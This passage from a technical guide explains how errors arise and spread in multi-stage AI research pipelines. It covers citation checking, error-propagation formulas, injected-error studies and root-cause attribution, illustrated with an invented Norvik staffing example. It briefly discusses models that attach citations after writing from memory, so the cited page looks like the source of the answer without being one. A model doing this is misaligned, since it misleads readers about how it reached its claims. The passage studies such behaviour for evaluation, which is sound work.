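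This doesn't mean that most wrong answers begin in the writing stage. CLAIMPROBE compares claims with the retrieved evidence, so a report that accurately repeats false information from a page can pass. CLAIMWRITER also extracts facts from the sources again, so some of the improvement may come from bypassing faulty notes. Leung and colleagues counted wrong answers in a simpler pipeline and attributed only about a third of them to writing. Both results can be right, because a pipeline that retrieves the wrong year's figure and reports it accurately gives a wrong answer without adding an unsupported claim.

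Hirsch and colleagues traced unsupported sentences in final reports back through the three systems they tested. The agent that assembles the report caused 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit. The rest of MS-Agent's errors came from the agent that writes the chapters. About 70% of the AI-Q assembling agent's errors were citation faults rather than inventions. The agent might use a note that had no citation, drop a note's citation, or keep only some of the citations a claim needed.

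The method stops at the first error it finds when tracing backward, so it can miss an earlier one. If the notes contain an invented fact and the final writer also drops the citation, the method attributes the error only to the writer. This could be common in AI-Q, whose research notes had mistakes in 70.8% of the sampled sentences. Passages copied from a single document had problems only 3.8% of the time.

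Hirsch's team therefore gave the assembling agent these passages instead of the notes. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. In a separate test, they kept the notes but told the agent not to use information without a citation, which raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. Neither change noticeably affected the quality of the reports. With only 50 questions, each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the true gains could be smaller. Still, both changes are easy to try.

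### Citations added after the fact

A model can write a sentence first and look for a source afterwards. If it recalls Norvik's 12.5% from its training and then finds the staff report to cite, the answer scores as a success on both citation precision and citation recall, even though the model did not use the report to produce it.

The citation is still useful to a reader who only wants to know whether the figure has support, but it is weaker evidence that the system researches questions properly. A model that searches for support for an answer it remembers may stop at the first page that agrees, and when its memory is wrong, that page may be outdated or carelessly written.

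There seems to be little direct evidence on how often systems work this way. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited. The model may have relied on extracts in the search results, so this doesn't show that it wrote its claims first. The researchers argue that reading full documents helps reduce smoothing, yet Luna was one of the two systems that smoothed least, so other differences between the systems must matter more.

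If the trajectory shows that the system fetched a page only after it wrote the sentence, the page can't have been the basis for it. If the system fetched the page first and the passage was in the writing stage's input, that stage could have used the passage, but may not have. To find out, a checker can change the figure in the passage and run the writing stage again, as in the test of the reasoning stage. Wu similarly changed the sources of finished reports. CLAIMWRITER carried the changed facts into the revised reports more often than the other methods of updating them, and at lower cost.

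References that don't exist are a simpler problem, and software can prevent them. In *SearchArt* (2026), a program builds the reference list from the stored evidence records, so each number corresponds to one record. The model can't invent an entry, but it still selects the number for each sentence and can select the wrong one. Systems without such protection do invent links. According to the blog post *Citation theatre*, an April 2026 study by Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch found that 3% to 13% of the links it tested were hallucinated and that 5% to 18% didn't open.

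### Checking claim by claim

A checker needs the final answer, the cited pages and everything else that the system retrieved. It's best to use the copies saved in the trajectory, because web pages change. The check has five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims and note which citation applies to each. Keep dates, conditions and words such as "about" or "may" with the claim they qualify, and treat a cause as a separate claim.
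2. Open each cited source and find the passage that is supposed to support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, distinguish three requirements here: the source has to be accessible, relevant and consistent with the claim. A working link meets only the first.
3. Record whether the source supports the claim, supports part of it, contradicts it or doesn't settle it.
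4. If the cited source doesn't fully support the claim, search the other retrieved evidence. If another source supports it, correct the citation. If none does, remove or weaken the claim, or search again.
5. Read the retrieved evidence for anything that the answer left out and that would change its meaning.

*CompareDR* (2026), a test for comparing research reports, applies similar labels twice, once to the citation and once to the fact. A claim with a bad citation can therefore still count as true if other evidence supports it. Under the test's instructions, the judge model must not treat a failure to fetch a source as contradicting the claim, and must not fill gaps from memory.

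The Norvik sentence contains five claims:

| Claim | Cited staff report | Other retrieved pages | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 full-time staff in Germany in 2023 | Gives the figure | Not needed | Keep |
| 900 full-time staff in Germany in 2024 | Gives the figure | Not needed | Keep |
| Growth of 12.5% | Follows from the two figures | Not needed | Keep |
| Norvik has a new factory in Leipzig | No mention | No mention | Remove |
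| The factory caused the growth | No mention | No mention | Remove |

Nothing the system retrieved mentions the factory, so the fourth claim is a fabrication. If the system had also retrieved a newspaper article about the factory's opening, the fourth claim would be a misattribution, and the system could cite the article instead. The fifth claim would still need its own evidence, because the factory's workers might all have moved from another Norvik site in Germany, leaving the total unchanged.

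Splitting the sentence into claims also affects its score. Its one citation applies to five claims and supports three, so precision and recall are both 60%. A checker that treated the whole sentence as one claim would give it 0% if it required full support, or 100% if it accepted partial support. Published rates are hard to compare unless the audits split the text and treat partial support the same way.

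In this case, the repair is to end the sentence after "900 in 2024". The user didn't ask for a reason, so the answer loses nothing. But deletion can sometimes remove too much. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared several ways of repairing unsupported claims in 916 answers. In one answer, deleting a claim with an unsupported date also removed a supported detail. In another, the system tried to repair a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere by replacing it with a sentence from the source about the menu.

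Having a model rewrite the claims kept more of the useful content than deleting them, but it also left more hallucination, according to all three judge models. Rewriting lowered the measured hallucination rate by 28 percentage points with one judge, 21 with another and only 1.5 with the third. A builder who changes the writing stage should therefore use the same judge before and after, and check some of its decisions by hand.

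People aren't always reliable judges either. *DeepFact* (2026), a study of checking expert-level reports, notes that verifying a single claim can take hours and that a report can contain hundreds of claims. PhD-level specialists working without assistance were right on only 60.8% of claims with known answers. If an automatic checker disagrees with a human label on a difficult claim, someone should recheck the source before deciding which is wrong.

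## Estimating how far an early error travels

The checks described so far find errors at single stages, but a builder also needs to know how much an error at one stage affects the final answer. In the Norvik run that used 750 as the 2023 figure, one wrong label made the answer wrong because no later stage corrected it. Two simple formulas give a first estimate of how often this happens, one for pipelines that never correct an earlier error and one for pipelines that sometimes do.

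### Multiplying the success rates

Suppose that each of the four stages does its job correctly 95% of the time, and that the answer is right only if all four do. The share of right answers is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.815

or 81.5%. Four stages that each look reliable give a wrong answer to nearly one question in five.

Now suppose that three stages are right 99% of the time and one is right 80% of the time:

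0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.776

The average success rate per stage has barely changed (94.25% instead of 95%), but the overall success rate falls to 77.6%, and the weak stage causes most of the loss. Making the other three stages perfect would raise the overall rate only to 80%, while improving the weak stage to 95% would raise the overall rate to 92.2%.

This product rule assumes that the stages fail independently, meaning that a failure at one stage doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. That is often untrue, because a confusing question can cause trouble at every stage. The pipeline gets 95% of questions right if all four stages fail on the same 5%, but only 80% if they always fail on different questions. So when each stage is measured separately at 95%, the pipeline's accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 95%, and the product rule's estimate of 81.5% is near the bottom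 of that range.

A builder can avoid the problem by measuring each stage's success rate only on runs in which every earlier stage was right. The product of those rates equals the share of runs in which all the stages were right, whether or not their failures are related.

The rule also assumes that any error ruins the answer and that no later stage repairs it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make the same assumptions to estimate how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the number of steps it can complete with an overall success rate of *s* is about

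*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to about 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point lets the model complete a task ten times longer at the same odds, which matters a great deal for an agent that runs a hundred searches.

### Allowing for repair

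Later stages do sometimes correct earlier ones. A reasoning stage that receives the whole staff table may notice that 750 belongs to 2022. To allow for this, let *p* be the share of runs in which everything the pipeline has passed on so far is correct. Suppose that a correct state stays correct through the next stage with probability *a*, and that the stage repairs a wrong one with probability *r*. The share that is correct afterwards is

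*p*<sub>next</sub> = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*

With *a* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.2, and starting from a question that is itself correct, the results are:

| Steps | No repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 90.3% | 91.3% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 88.4% |
| 4 | 81.5% | 86.3% |
| 20 | 35.8% | 80.1% |

Repair adds only about five points over four steps, but over 20 steps it makes the difference between a usable system and a hopeless one. Without repair, the share of correct runs keeps falling towards zero. With repair, it levels off at

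*r* / (1 − *a* + *r*) = 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8

When 80% of runs are correct, gains and losses cancel out. In every 100 runs, each step spoils 5% of the 80 correct ones and repairs 20% of the 20 wrong ones, which is four runs in each case.

The same stages can therefore improve a poor draft and damage a good one. A system that starts at 60% rises to 65% after one step and continues towards 80%, while one that starts at 100% falls towards 80%.

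These formulas come from research on models that revise their own answers. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) defines *a* and *r* for one round of revision, and *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the long-run level for many rounds. In that setting, the model repeats the same task and is given only its latest answer, so it's reasonable to treat both probabilities as constant for a given question. The stages of a pipeline perform different tasks, so each needs its own *a* and *r*.

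The model can also be used to measure how far an early error travels, by comparing runs that are right after the first stage with runs that are wrong. After three more stages, about 88% of the runs that began right are right, as are about 46% of those that began wrong. The gap shrinks from 100 percentage points to about 42 because each stage multiplies it by *a* − *r*, or 0.75. Without repair, the gap would still be about 86 points.

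The information a stage receives probably affects *r* more than anything else. If a writing stage receives only "growth: 20%", its model can't detect that the calculation started from the wrong year, however capable the model is.

### False figures in a financial pipeline

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, put wrong numbers into a four-agent pipeline and followed them to the end. A Researcher extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, a Writer turns the results into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a Reviewer checks that the report is consistent. Each agent after the Researcher receives only the text from the agent before it.

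The researchers used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about the filings of US companies. They changed 346 figures in the Researcher's output, two or three per question. They shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

The paper's example of how an early error can spread is about Boeing. The Researcher gives the company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses the wrong number to calculate a rise of 8.3%. The Writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the Reviewer approves the analysis as sound. The text now attaches a trend and a cause to the false number and no longer includes anything that would contradict it.

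To measure how easy the errors were to find, Singh and Pawar had GPT-4o, without access to the filings, audit the text after each agent. They also ran a program that compared the numbers with the true ones.

| Text checked | GPT-4o | Program | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

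Detection fell most between the Researcher and the Analyst, when plain figures became calculations. The Reviewer made little difference. Stronger models did better on the Researcher's text. Qwen3.5 found 87.0% of the errors there, but even it missed some dollar amounts. A cost that is 15% too high can look plausible to a model that doesn't have the filing.

The falling rates are hard to interpret because each is a share of all 346 errors, so an error that the Writer left out would count as undetected. GPT-4o may have found considerably more than 50.9% of the errors that were still in the final text.

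In another experiment, Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash in three ways: with no checks, with one check after the last agent, and with a gate after each agent that passed corrections on to the next.

| | No checks | Final check | Gates between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected errors in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports without injected errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
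| Quality score out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates clearly worked. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the choice of method, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the final check could report errors but not correct them. Its 58.4% is essentially the unchecked result. A final check that could repair the report or send it back might have done much better, since the program in the earlier experiment still found 67.1% of the errors after the last agent.

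The gates also had the known true values to check each number against. A working pipeline has only the pages it retrieved, which may be incomplete or wrong, so 16.2% is probably close to the best that such gates could achieve. Only one of their 266 interventions was a false alarm, but in 87 of them the next agent dropped the wrong number without using the right one, leaving a gap in the report. These gaps may partly explain the lower quality scores, which measured internal consistency and gave no credit for factual accuracy.

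### What the escape probabilities measure

Singh and Pawar summarize their results as three "escape probabilities", one for each handover between agents: 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. These can be read as the chance that an error passes from one agent to the next, which would mean that nearly nine in ten errors get through the last handover. Singh and Pawar describe those errors as practically unrecoverable.

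The numbers actually describe the gates. Each is 100% minus the share of errors that the gate at that handover caught. The gate after the Researcher caught 75.4%, so its escape probability is 24.6%. These shares also appear to count all 346 errors, including those that had already disappeared from the text. The paper separately gives the share of errors still present after each agent, so it's possible to estimate how well each gate did on the errors it could have caught:

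| Gate after | Errors still in the text | Caught, of all errors | Caught, of those in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | About 78% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | About 74% |
| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | About 43% |

The last gate was weaker than the other two, but it still caught more than 40% of the errors that reached it. Its escape probability of 89.3% is high mainly because few errors were left to catch.

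Singh and Pawar multiply the three probabilities to predict how many errors will survive:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

The calculation predicts that 10.6% of the errors will reach the final reports, but 16.2% did. The paper attributes the difference to numbers that changed format, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B". A more important reason is that multiplying the miss rates assumes the gates miss errors independently. The first gate caught 75.4% of the errors and all three together caught 76.9%, so the later gates mostly caught the same errors again. The other 23.1% got past every gate, more than twice the prediction. Only 16.2% reached the final reports, presumably because some of the uncaught errors dropped out along the way.

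Some errors disappeared even without gates. In the unchecked pipeline, 96.8% of the injected errors were detectable at the start, 92.2% after the Analyst, 65.9% after the Writer and 60.7% after the Reviewer. An error therefore had about a 95% chance of surviving the Analyst, 71% the Writer and 92% the Reviewer. These are the rates to use for estimating how far an error travels in a similar pipeline. Most of the loss happened at the Writer, which had to fit its report into a few hundred words and could leave figures out. Survival fell at every step, although Singh and Pawar expect that adding more agents to an unchecked pipeline would push it above 60.7%.

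An error can still affect a report after the wrong number itself disappears. The count seems to rely on finding the changed figure. If the Writer had kept the 8.3% rise but left out the $71.2 billion figure behind it, the error would have counted as gone even though the report was still wrong. The true share of affected reports could therefore be higher than these figures.

### A chain in which errors faded

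Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, seem to have found the opposite. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general subjects, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. The first agent answered a prompt, and each later agent rewrote the answer after seeing the prompt and all earlier versions. The models made the errors in these runs themselves.

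A program split each response into claims, gave each claim a hallucination score from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores. In chains of three agents, the average fell from 0.422 for the first to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

It may seem odd that both numbers fell, but the hallucination score isn't the share of claims that are false. It combines a model's judgment with a measure of how closely each claim resembles a list of reference facts, so a true claim in unusual words can get a poor score. The comparison with other methods shows how far the two measures can diverge:

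| Method | Hallucination score (lower is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.417 | 0.792 |
| One agent, reasoning step by step | 0.398 | 0.801 |
| One agent with retrieved documents | 0.352 | 0.815 |
| Chain of three agents | 0.272 | 0.769 |

The chain has the best hallucination score and the worst accuracy. Someone who wanted correct answers would choose the single agent with documents.

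The fall in the score also has two possible causes that the main results can't separate. Each model's average score exactly matches the average for one position, so GPT-5.3 seems to have always gone first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The third agent may have done better because it had two drafts to work from or because it was a different model.

Another test by Jamshidi and colleagues helps to answer this because it varied the order of the models. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first, but 0.326 and 0.338 in the two orders in which it went last, so revision seems to help, lowering the score by roughly 0.09. Putting LLaMA last instead lowered it by roughly another 0.065. On these figures, somewhat more than half of the improvement came from revision and the rest from the choice of last model. With GPT-5.3 last, accuracy was 0.789 or 0.791, about the same as for a first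 draft. The small loss of accuracy in the main runs may therefore have more to do with LLaMA than with the number of agents.

### Why the two results seem to conflict

The two experiments differ in how the errors arose, what later agents could see, and how the researchers scored the results. The difference in scoring seems to explain much of the apparent conflict. In the unchecked financial pipeline, about 63% of the injected errors present at the start remained at the end. In *Hallucination Cascade*, the final score was about 64% of the initial one. The close match is partly luck, since the two numbers measure different things, but in both cases roughly a third of the measured error disappeared without any outside check.

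The researchers describe the results so differently partly because of how they count a claim that disappears. Singh and Pawar's detection test counts a missing error as undetected, which makes the pipeline look worse, while *Hallucination Cascade* leaves it out of the average, which makes the chain look better. Suppose a response has ten claims, four of them false, and each false claim scores 1 and each true claim 0. The average is 0.4. If the next agent deletes two of the false claims, the average falls to 2/8, or 0.25, although the response contains no more correct information than before.

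Deletion wasn't the main reason for the improvement in *Hallucination Cascade*, however. When the researchers matched claims between one agent and the next, they classed 35.2% as corrected, 19.4% as weakened and 11.4% as deleted. Another 21.3% were hallucinations that stayed the same, and 7.3% were hallucinations that got worse. Most of the rest were true claims that an agent spoiled or removed.

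The information available to later agents probably explains why so many of the claims were corrected. Several models can describe how photosynthesis works, so a later agent can often fix a mistake about it from memory. The cost of goods sold in one company's filing is much harder to recall, and the agents after the Researcher couldn't look it up. Singh and Pawar's gates partly test this idea because they gave later agents the right values without changing the pipeline or the injected errors. With the gates, the share of errors corrected rose from 26.6% to 54.0%.

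It is unclear whether injected errors behave differently from natural ones. An injected number may be easier to repair because it can clash with the text around it. A natural error may be harder to catch because the next model may be prone to the same mistake. Jamshidi and colleagues list chains with injected errors in their experimental design but give no table of results for them. Settling the question would require running both kinds of error through the same pipeline and comparing how many of each it corrects.

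For a builder, the practical lesson is to follow what happens to each error instead of relying on one score. If the evidence stage labels 750 as Norvik's 2023 figure, the final answer could take several forms:

| Final answer | Contains "750"? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 20%, from 750 to 900 | Yes | Wrong |
| Growth of 20% | No | Wrong, and harder to check |
| Growth to 900 people | No | True, but doesn't answer the question |
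| Growth of 12.5%, from 800 to 900 | No | Right |

A program that searched for "750" would treat the last three as repaired, although only one of them gives the user the right percentage.

### Models that see their own errors

In the cases described so far, an error spread because a later step used it as a premise. Earlier errors can also make a model more likely to make new, unrelated ones, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

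They tested it with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to numbers. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without working through intermediate steps, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

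The researchers then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model correctly added the new number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so old errors couldn't lower the score simply by carrying over. Accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models handled a long, error-free history almost perfectly, but errors in the history made them less accurate too.

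One likely explanation is that a language model learns to continue text in the way that best fits what came before, and another mistake fits well after a history full of mistakes. Zhang and colleagues observed related behavior when models invented reasons to support a wrong answer.

Reasoning models may largely avoid self-conditioning. With reasoning mode on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so self-conditioning probably affects them less than it affected the models in the main experiment. But the test covered only one family of reasoning models and one very simple task.

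For models without reasoning, showing only the most recent turns helped. Asking the models to check their earlier answers didn't solve the problem, partly because they made mistakes while checking. Removing old turns is easy in this task because only the latest total matters. A research agent can't safely forget the user's restrictions or the sources it has read, although it could leave out failed attempts and rejected conclusions.

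Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs on three more realistic agent tests. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general research tasks), 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a simulated household test. These estimates are rough because the category includes agents that repeated a failed action or misjudged their own progress, and it's often a matter of opinion whether an earlier mistake caused that.

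Self-conditioning changes the pattern of errors in a way that an average can hide. An agent that looks up ten separate facts and gets each one right 95% of the time makes no errors in about 60% of its runs. If its success rate falls to 80% after its first mistake, the share of error-free runs stays the same, because the drop affects only runs that already contain a mistake. But the average number of errors in those other runs rises from about 1.2 to 2.0.

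### Errors that cluster

There is other evidence that errors don't accumulate evenly. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) criticizes a well-known argument that long outputs are bound to fail. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If 1% of tokens were wrong, a passage of 100 tokens would be fully correct only about 37% of the time, and a long report almost never. The paper's objection is that most tokens hardly matter. A few key tokens determine whether the passage is right, so it uses two error rates:

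*P*(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*<sub>key</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *e*<sub>non</sub>)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>

Here *n* is the number of tokens, *k* is the number of key tokens, and *e*<sub>key</sub> and *e*<sub>non</sub> are the error rates for key tokens and for the rest. In an invented example with 1,000 tokens, if every token has a 1% error rate, the chance that all are correct is less than 0.01%. If only 20 key tokens have that rate and the others have a rate of 0.001%, the chance is about 81%.

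The same reasoning applies to a pipeline. The Norvik answer depends on a few decisions, such as which employees to count, which years to compare and which figure to divide by. A builder using the product rule should therefore count such decisions, not words or model calls. But the two-rate formula still treats errors as independent, so it can't explain why some runs contain many errors and others none.

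Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied how success changes as tasks get longer. They collected more than 3,100 runs by agents on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and made the tasks harder by adding subtasks. Success often held up or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply, whereas the product rule predicts the largest losses, in percentage points, at the beginning. Part of the drop may come from how they measured length, since one extra subtask can add several actions. They also found that mistakes in dividing up a task often came early and affected everything that followed. In one database example, an early table included deleted records, which inflated the results of every later analysis that used it.

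*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model", meaning a baseline for comparison with real results. It describes a test in which agents ran a simulated vending machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which mistakes led to more mistakes and it rarely recovered. These breakdowns showed no clear connection with how full the model's context window was, so running out of space doesn't seem to explain them. The survey concludes that long runs tend to end either well or very badly, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict what triggers a collapse.

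Many claims in a deep research report may depend on one early conclusion. If the system wrongly concludes at the start that Norvik had 750 full-time staff in Germany in 2023, the growth rate, the comparison with competitors and the forecast for next year can all be wrong. A checker who counted these as separate errors would conclude that the system was unreliable throughout, even though correcting the label on the staff figure would fix them all.

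Averages don't show whether errors cluster. Suppose two systems each write 100 reports of 20 claims, and 90% of each system's claims are true. The first system makes two errors in every report. The second writes 90 reports with no errors and ten in which every claim is false. A reader who finds a false claim in a report from the first system should expect one more, but a reader who finds one in a report from the second should discard the whole report. A builder should therefore record the number of errors in each report as well as the overall error rate.

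### Measuring it in a particular pipeline

None of these published rates will apply directly to another system, including those that Zhan and colleagues report for deep research agents on DeepHalluBench. A builder can measure how far an error travels by taking saved runs with known answers and restarting them from the middle:

1. Choose runs in which everything was correct up to a certain stage. Run the remaining stages again from that point, several times, and record how often the answer is right.
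2. Put one realistic error into the saved material and repeat the runs. Errors copied from real failures are better than random changes, which a model may find easier to spot. Include the same sources that later stages would normally see.
3. Classify each answer as right, wrong or incomplete, and look for consequences of the error as well as the original wrong value.

Suppose the pipeline gives the right Norvik answer in 90 of 100 runs when the evidence is correct, but in only 35 of 100 when the evidence labels 750 as the 2023 figure. The error lowers accuracy by 55 percentage points in the runs where it occurs. If the evidence stage makes this kind of error in 4% of runs, overall accuracy falls by 0.04 × 55, or 2.2 points. An error that occurs in 10% of runs but lowers accuracy in those runs by only 5 points, because later stages nearly always repair it, reduces overall accuracy by 0.5 points.

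## Finding which stage failed and where the error began

Two of the faulty Norvik runs gave the same wrong answer, growth of 20%. In one, the plan left out "full-time". In the other, the evidence stage recorded the 2022 figure of 750 as the figure for 2023. If the system reports only the percentage, nobody can tell from the answer which error caused it. A builder needs to know, because the first error calls for a better restatement of the question and the second calls for better handling of dates.

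### Working through the trajectory

Finding the cause takes four steps:

1. Split the trajectory into claims and actions. "Norvik had 750 full-time staff in Germany in 2023" is a claim, and "search for Norvik's 2023 staff report" is an action.
2. Go through them in order and check each one against what the system had at that point, meaning the question and the pages retrieved so far.
3. Note the first faulty step whose result a later step used. A bad guess that the agent soon dropped doesn't matter.
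4. Correct that step and nothing else, then run the rest of the pipeline again several times. For comparison, do the same with the faulty step left in.

For the two Norvik runs, the second step gives these results:

| Step | Run that lost "full-time" | Run that misdated the 750 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Omits a restriction | Matches the question |
| Evidence | Right figures for that plan | Wrong year |
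| Calculation | Right for the figures received | Right for the figures received |
| Answer | Matches the calculation | Matches the calculation |

Each run has only one faulty step. A checker who compared every step with the true figures would also mark the calculations as wrong, although the reasoning stage made no error of its own.

The fourth step requires reruns because a stage can be faulty without affecting the answer. It compares reruns with and without the correction because models vary from run to run. Suppose the answer is right in nine of ten reruns with the correction. If it is also right in eight of ten reruns without it, the correction made little difference, and the original failure was mostly due to chance. If it is right in only one of ten without it, the correction probably made the difference.

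When the builder knows the right answer, a pipeline with fixed stages allows a quicker test. The builder replaces the output of one stage with a correct version, starting with the plan, and runs the later stages again:

| Passed to the later stages | Run that lost "full-time" | Run that misdated the 750 |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 20% | 20% |
| Correct plan | 12.5% | 20% |
| Correct evidence | 12.5% | 12.5% |

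The stage that failed is the first one whose replacement produces 12.5%. In the second run, the plan was already correct, so replacing it changes nothing as long as the evidence stage repeats its mistake. An agent that moves back and forth between searching and reasoning has no clear boundaries between stages, so a checker has to examine its trajectory step by step.

### A formal definition of the root error

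Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, a test of how well models can find the origin of an error, define the root error formally. Let τ be a trajectory, *y*(τ) its answer and *y*<sub>true</sub> the correct answer. Replacing step *t* with its correct counterpart and running the later steps again gives a new trajectory, τ<sup>(*t*)</sup>. The steps that could have saved the answer are

*H*(τ) = { *t* : *y*(τ) ≠ *y*<sub>true</sub> and *y*(τ<sup>(*t*)</sup>) = *y*<sub>true</sub> }

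and the root error is the earliest of them:

*t*<sub>root</sub> = min *H*(τ)

Choosing the earliest step whose correction fixes the answer is essential, because correcting a late step nearly always fixes it. For example, replacing the final answer with "12.5%" would fix both Norvik runs but would not show what went wrong.

The definition depends on what counts as the correct counterpart. In the misdated run, a checker could relabel the 750 as the 2022 figure. If the rerun can't search for the missing 2023 figure, it should end with "not found". That is better than answering 20%, but it isn't the right answer, so the formula wouldn't identify the mislabeling as the root error. For the formula to do so, the checker has to supply the 800 or let the system search again.

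Allowing a very wide choice of replacements causes the opposite problem, in which a sound step can be identified as the cause. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a model write several alternatives for a step and treats the step as responsible if any of them turns failure into success. The plan in the misdated run was sound, but adding "use only figures dated 31 December 2023" to it might well have prevented the error, so the method could identify the plan as the cause. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which scores a diagnosis by whether the proposed fix works in a rerun, acknowledges that a fix can work without addressing the earliest cause.

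Some runs have no root error under this definition. Suppose the plan omits "full-time" and the reasoning stage also divides by the later year. The answer is (1,200 − 1,000) / 1,200, or 16.7%. Correcting only the plan gives 11.1% if the reasoning stage repeats its mistake, and correcting only the division gives 20%. Neither correction gives the right answer, so *H*(τ) is empty. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) allows for such cases by testing groups of steps as well as single steps.

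*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead divides responsibility among the steps using the Shapley value from game theory. A step's Shapley value is how much correcting it improves the result, averaged over every order in which the corrections could be made. In the Norvik case, whichever correction comes second makes the answer right, so each error gets half the responsibility. In a test on a simulated system with two interacting errors planted, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, and almost nothing to a third step. These shares add up to nearly the true total of 0.91, but the simulation was far simpler than a research agent.

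### What DeepHalluBench measures

Zhan and colleagues audited whole trajectories instead of looking for one decisive step. In the revised version of their paper, DeepHalluBench sorts errors into four kinds:

- **Grounding:** the share of claims that are fabricated or misattributed.
- **Intent:** the share of actions that deviate from the request, plus the share of the user's requirements that no action addressed.
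- **Noise-induced:** a score for relevant evidence that the system retrieved but didn't use.
- **Propagation:** the share of actions that build on an earlier hallucinated claim.

The noise score needs some explanation. A program groups retrieved passages with similar content and ranks the groups by their relevance to the question. Each group that the system ignored adds a penalty of

*S* × *N* / *R*

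where *S* is the number of passages in the group, *R* is its rank, and *N* is the number of lower-ranked groups that the system did use. Ignoring a group of three passages ranked second, while using four less relevant groups, costs 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. The score is the total penalty divided by an estimate of the worst possible total, so 0.3 doesn't mean that the system ignored 30% of the evidence.

The researchers chose the questions to provoke failure. They had two open-source agents work on 322 candidate questions and kept the 75 that caused the most hallucination. They then added 25 questions with no answer. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often these systems hallucinate in ordinary use:

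| System | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Noise score | Deviating actions | Neglected requirements | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | not visible | not visible | not visible |
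| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity and Qwen had almost the same share of ungrounded claims, between 22% and 23% (the sum of the first two columns). They differed more in the kind of error. OpenAI's system invented more and miscited less, and it missed far fewer of the user's requirements than any other system whose planning was visible.

All the systems tended to ignore evidence that appeared in only a few passages. Among the most relevant quarter of the groups, they ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones. This could matter for a question like Norvik's, where the decisive figure may be in a single table while many pages repeat an older figure.

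The questions without answers produced very different behavior. To make them, the researchers changed a detail in a solvable question, such as a date, so that nothing satisfied all its conditions. They ran these 25 questions and 25 answerable ones twice, and counted a result as correct if either run was right:

| System | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable questions correct | Reported no answer, all questions |
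|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 12% | 0% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 28% | 22% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 32% | 42% |
| Qwen | 0% | 72% | 60% |
| Grok | 24% | 8% | 10% |
| Salesforce | 0% | 80% | 80% |

Salesforce's system had the best overall score, 40%, but answered none of the answerable questions correctly. A program that always reported "no answer" would have scored 50%. Gemini reported "no answer" for 14% of the questions, and all of those questions apparently had answers.

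### Rare propagation and early errors

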